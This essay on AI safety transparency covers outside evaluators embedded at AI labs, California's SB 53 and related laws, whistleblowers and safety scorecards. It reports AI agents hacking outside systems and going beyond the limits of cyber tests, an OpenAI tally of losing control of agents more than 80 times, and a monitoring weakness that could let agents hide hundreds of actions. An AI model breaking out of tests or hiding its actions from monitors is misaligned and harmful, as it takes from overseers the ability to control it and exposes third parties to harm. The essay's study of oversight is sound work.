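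Some facts are useful to both defenders and rivals. When OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, they urged defenders to hurry but also revealed to every rival government that such discoveries were possible. Withholding the methods only made the discoveries harder to copy. In such cases, rivals could agree to report that a model has crossed a danger threshold, which safeguards are in place, and what defenders need to do, while keeping test scores and techniques private.

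## Independent evaluators, whistleblowers and public reporting

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. A company spokesman replied that the state appeared to be singling OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, which partly supports the reply. But the public can't tell whether OpenAI's rivals lose control of their agents as often as it does, and neither can OpenAI, since its rivals have little reason to show it their records.

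An evaluator who works inside several companies could confirm that one of them is careful without passing its secrets to a competitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. Evaluations with this kind of access would supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses require, and would let someone contradict a company that wrongly called its rivals reckless.

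### Money, access and publication

A company can steer an evaluation by choosing which claims the evaluator checks, even if it never lies. Suppose it makes ten claims about its safety practices and two are false. An evaluator who checks five at random has a 78 percent chance of picking at least one false claim. If the company chooses the five, it can leave out both false claims, and the evaluator will truthfully report that all five claims held up.

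Control over publication has a similar effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the post, so readers at least knew to be careful.

An evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. Anthropic acknowledges this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The policy also bars reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on the company for access, and may soften a report to be invited back.

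### Embedded evaluators

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators in Amodei's plan would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices and would report incidents.

Anthropic let in six METR employees on October 15 and gave them laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that other evaluators get less access. Those on the lowest of three tiers, including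 the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

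Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR is in a good position to do that because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

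OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
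| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. They also won't have access to Slack, where employees talk to each other. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

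This falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information. That month, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyber tests run by two outside partners. But fear of leaks doesn't explain why Anthropic, which also has secrets to protect, could give METR much more access a month earlier.

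### What outside reviewers have found

METR has had enough access to disagree with Anthropic about whether the company has passed its "highly capable" threshold. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic had told investors that it had not found any current model to be over the threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the acceleration had probably taken the company past it.

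The disagreement matters because crossing the threshold activates Anthropic's promises about competitors and requires an outside review of any Risk Report that the company has heavily redacted. METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed is too wide to settle the question, but Anthropic is no longer the only party with enough information to judge. Readers still have to trust METR on the details, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and METR disclosed that some of its most important findings were missing.

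Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports have also become fairly regular. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the reviews are slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

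Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could remove text it disliked and refuse future access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI.

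Government institutes have more authority but can run into the same obstacles. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that they did. Institutes do better with rivals' released products, which they can test without permission. For example, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and corrected a claim about the race by finding a much longer lag than DeepSeek's own results implied.

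### State laws and their first results

California was the first state to require some of this reporting. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarizes the main duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids retaliation against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue.

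New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

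SB 53's first big test went badly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The threshold covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these. A limited search found no public count of the incidents that developers have reported under the law. The state may know more than the public, since it also receives developers' summaries of internal risks.

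California learned more through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then cited the number against the company, but no court has yet ruled on his claims. If he wins, other developers may become more careful, but they may also keep fewer records of their failures. A reporting law can reduce this risk by requiring every developer to count the same kinds of incident, so that an honest company doesn't look worse than a secretive one.

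The hack persuaded Governor Gavin Newsom to reconsider ideas he had rejected in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop proposals for both, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, published on November 18, include mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom had already signed two related bills: SB 813, which sets up a framework for organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

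After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could lead to breaches of other organizations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would also bind OpenAI's competitors, just as Anthropic's proposed compulsory wait before using new models for research would bind Anthropic's.

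Finding people to do this checking may be difficult. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By the time Carnegie published it, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean a reviewer may be judging a future employer.

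### Employees and journalists who challenged a company

Employees know things that an evaluator would not think to ask about. In 2024, they helped change OpenAI's terms for departing employees. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April and gave up equity so that he could criticize the company. The terms had required departing employees to keep silent and had let OpenAI take back stock options. Altman later said the company had removed these clauses in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

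Another complaint that spring had a less certain result. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, although the company had promised it 20 percent of the total. Altman repeated the pledge after OpenAI had closed the team, but that doesn't show that anyone received the computing power.

Journalists can also compare a company's conduct with its old promises. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached the third. Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third level but had not fully done so. The company replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response to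 the article and acknowledged that a document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, but maintained that the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised were still missing. Anthropic did not reinstate the 2023 promise, and in 2026 it stopped organizing its industry recommendations around safety levels.

An employee's contact with evaluators can lead to a dispute with their employer, as it did at OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information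 and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the researchers did. Its remaining employees have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator. Apollo's agreement makes this harder by requiring its team to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches them. An employee with bad news about management might sensibly stay quiet, or go to the state under SB 53 instead.

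Anthropic's written rules are better on this point. Employees can report violations of the scaling policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice if the public version omitted anything important.

### Scorecards and the press

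Safety scorecards let readers compare companies without reading hundreds of pages, but they depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and other outside testers, and said it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model. This is useful, but readers can't tell from a list of testers whether OpenAI can approve what they publish, as it did with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A better scorecard would give separate marks for access, payment and control over publication.

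Reporters who check company claims sometimes repeat the race story without checking it. NBC Los Angeles' 2024 article *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* covered doubts about OpenAI's safety work and described the company in passing as a leader in "a generative AI arms race". The Indian Express called China the biggest obstacle to Amodei's September proposal, though only the last of his three steps needed China's agreement. A reporter who asked how long a proposed safeguard would take, and how that compared with the American lead, would help readers judge the argument.

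Much less of this checking happens in public in China, where the Communist Party controls the main news organizations. Chinese regulators have inspection powers but need not publish what they find. A limited search found no outside evaluator embedded at a Chinese developer and no Chinese equivalent of METR's report on the Hugging Face hack. Foreign institutes can test models that Chinese companies release but cannot see how the companies train and monitor them.

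The public record is therefore lopsided. An American who reads about OpenAI's 80 incidents and none at DeepSeek might conclude that Chinese companies are more careful. Someone who assumes China is hiding its accidents might conclude the opposite. Neither has evidence about how often Chinese agents escape, and either conclusion could become part of a self-justifying narrative.

### Whether disclosure changes safety decisions

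The best evidence that outside scrutiny changes anything comes from cases where evaluators found specific flaws. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, though the researchers had not verified the fixes. In 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits such work with real improvements in security.

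Those improvements came more from access than from disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. A company can fix a flaw after a private warning, but legislators and competitors cannot learn much from it when the full report is withheld.

Public disclosure has had its clearest effects on rules and promises. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack helped bring about Altman's pledge on evaluators, Newsom's change of mind and California's lawsuit. But OpenAI was disclosing an accident that had already happened, and an evaluator's warning that one was likely might have achieved much less. A limited search found no company that had publicly said it delayed a model because of an outside evaluator's findings. Anthropic announced its training delay within weeks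 of METR's estimate that the company's progress had doubled, but the timing alone doesn't show that the estimate led to the delay.

Companies could make the effect of independent evaluation easier to measure by giving the evaluator, before work begins, a sealed note of the planned release date and safeguards. The evaluator could later publish the note alongside what the company did. This comparison would miss some of the benefit, because a company that expects an evaluation may improve its plans before writing them down.
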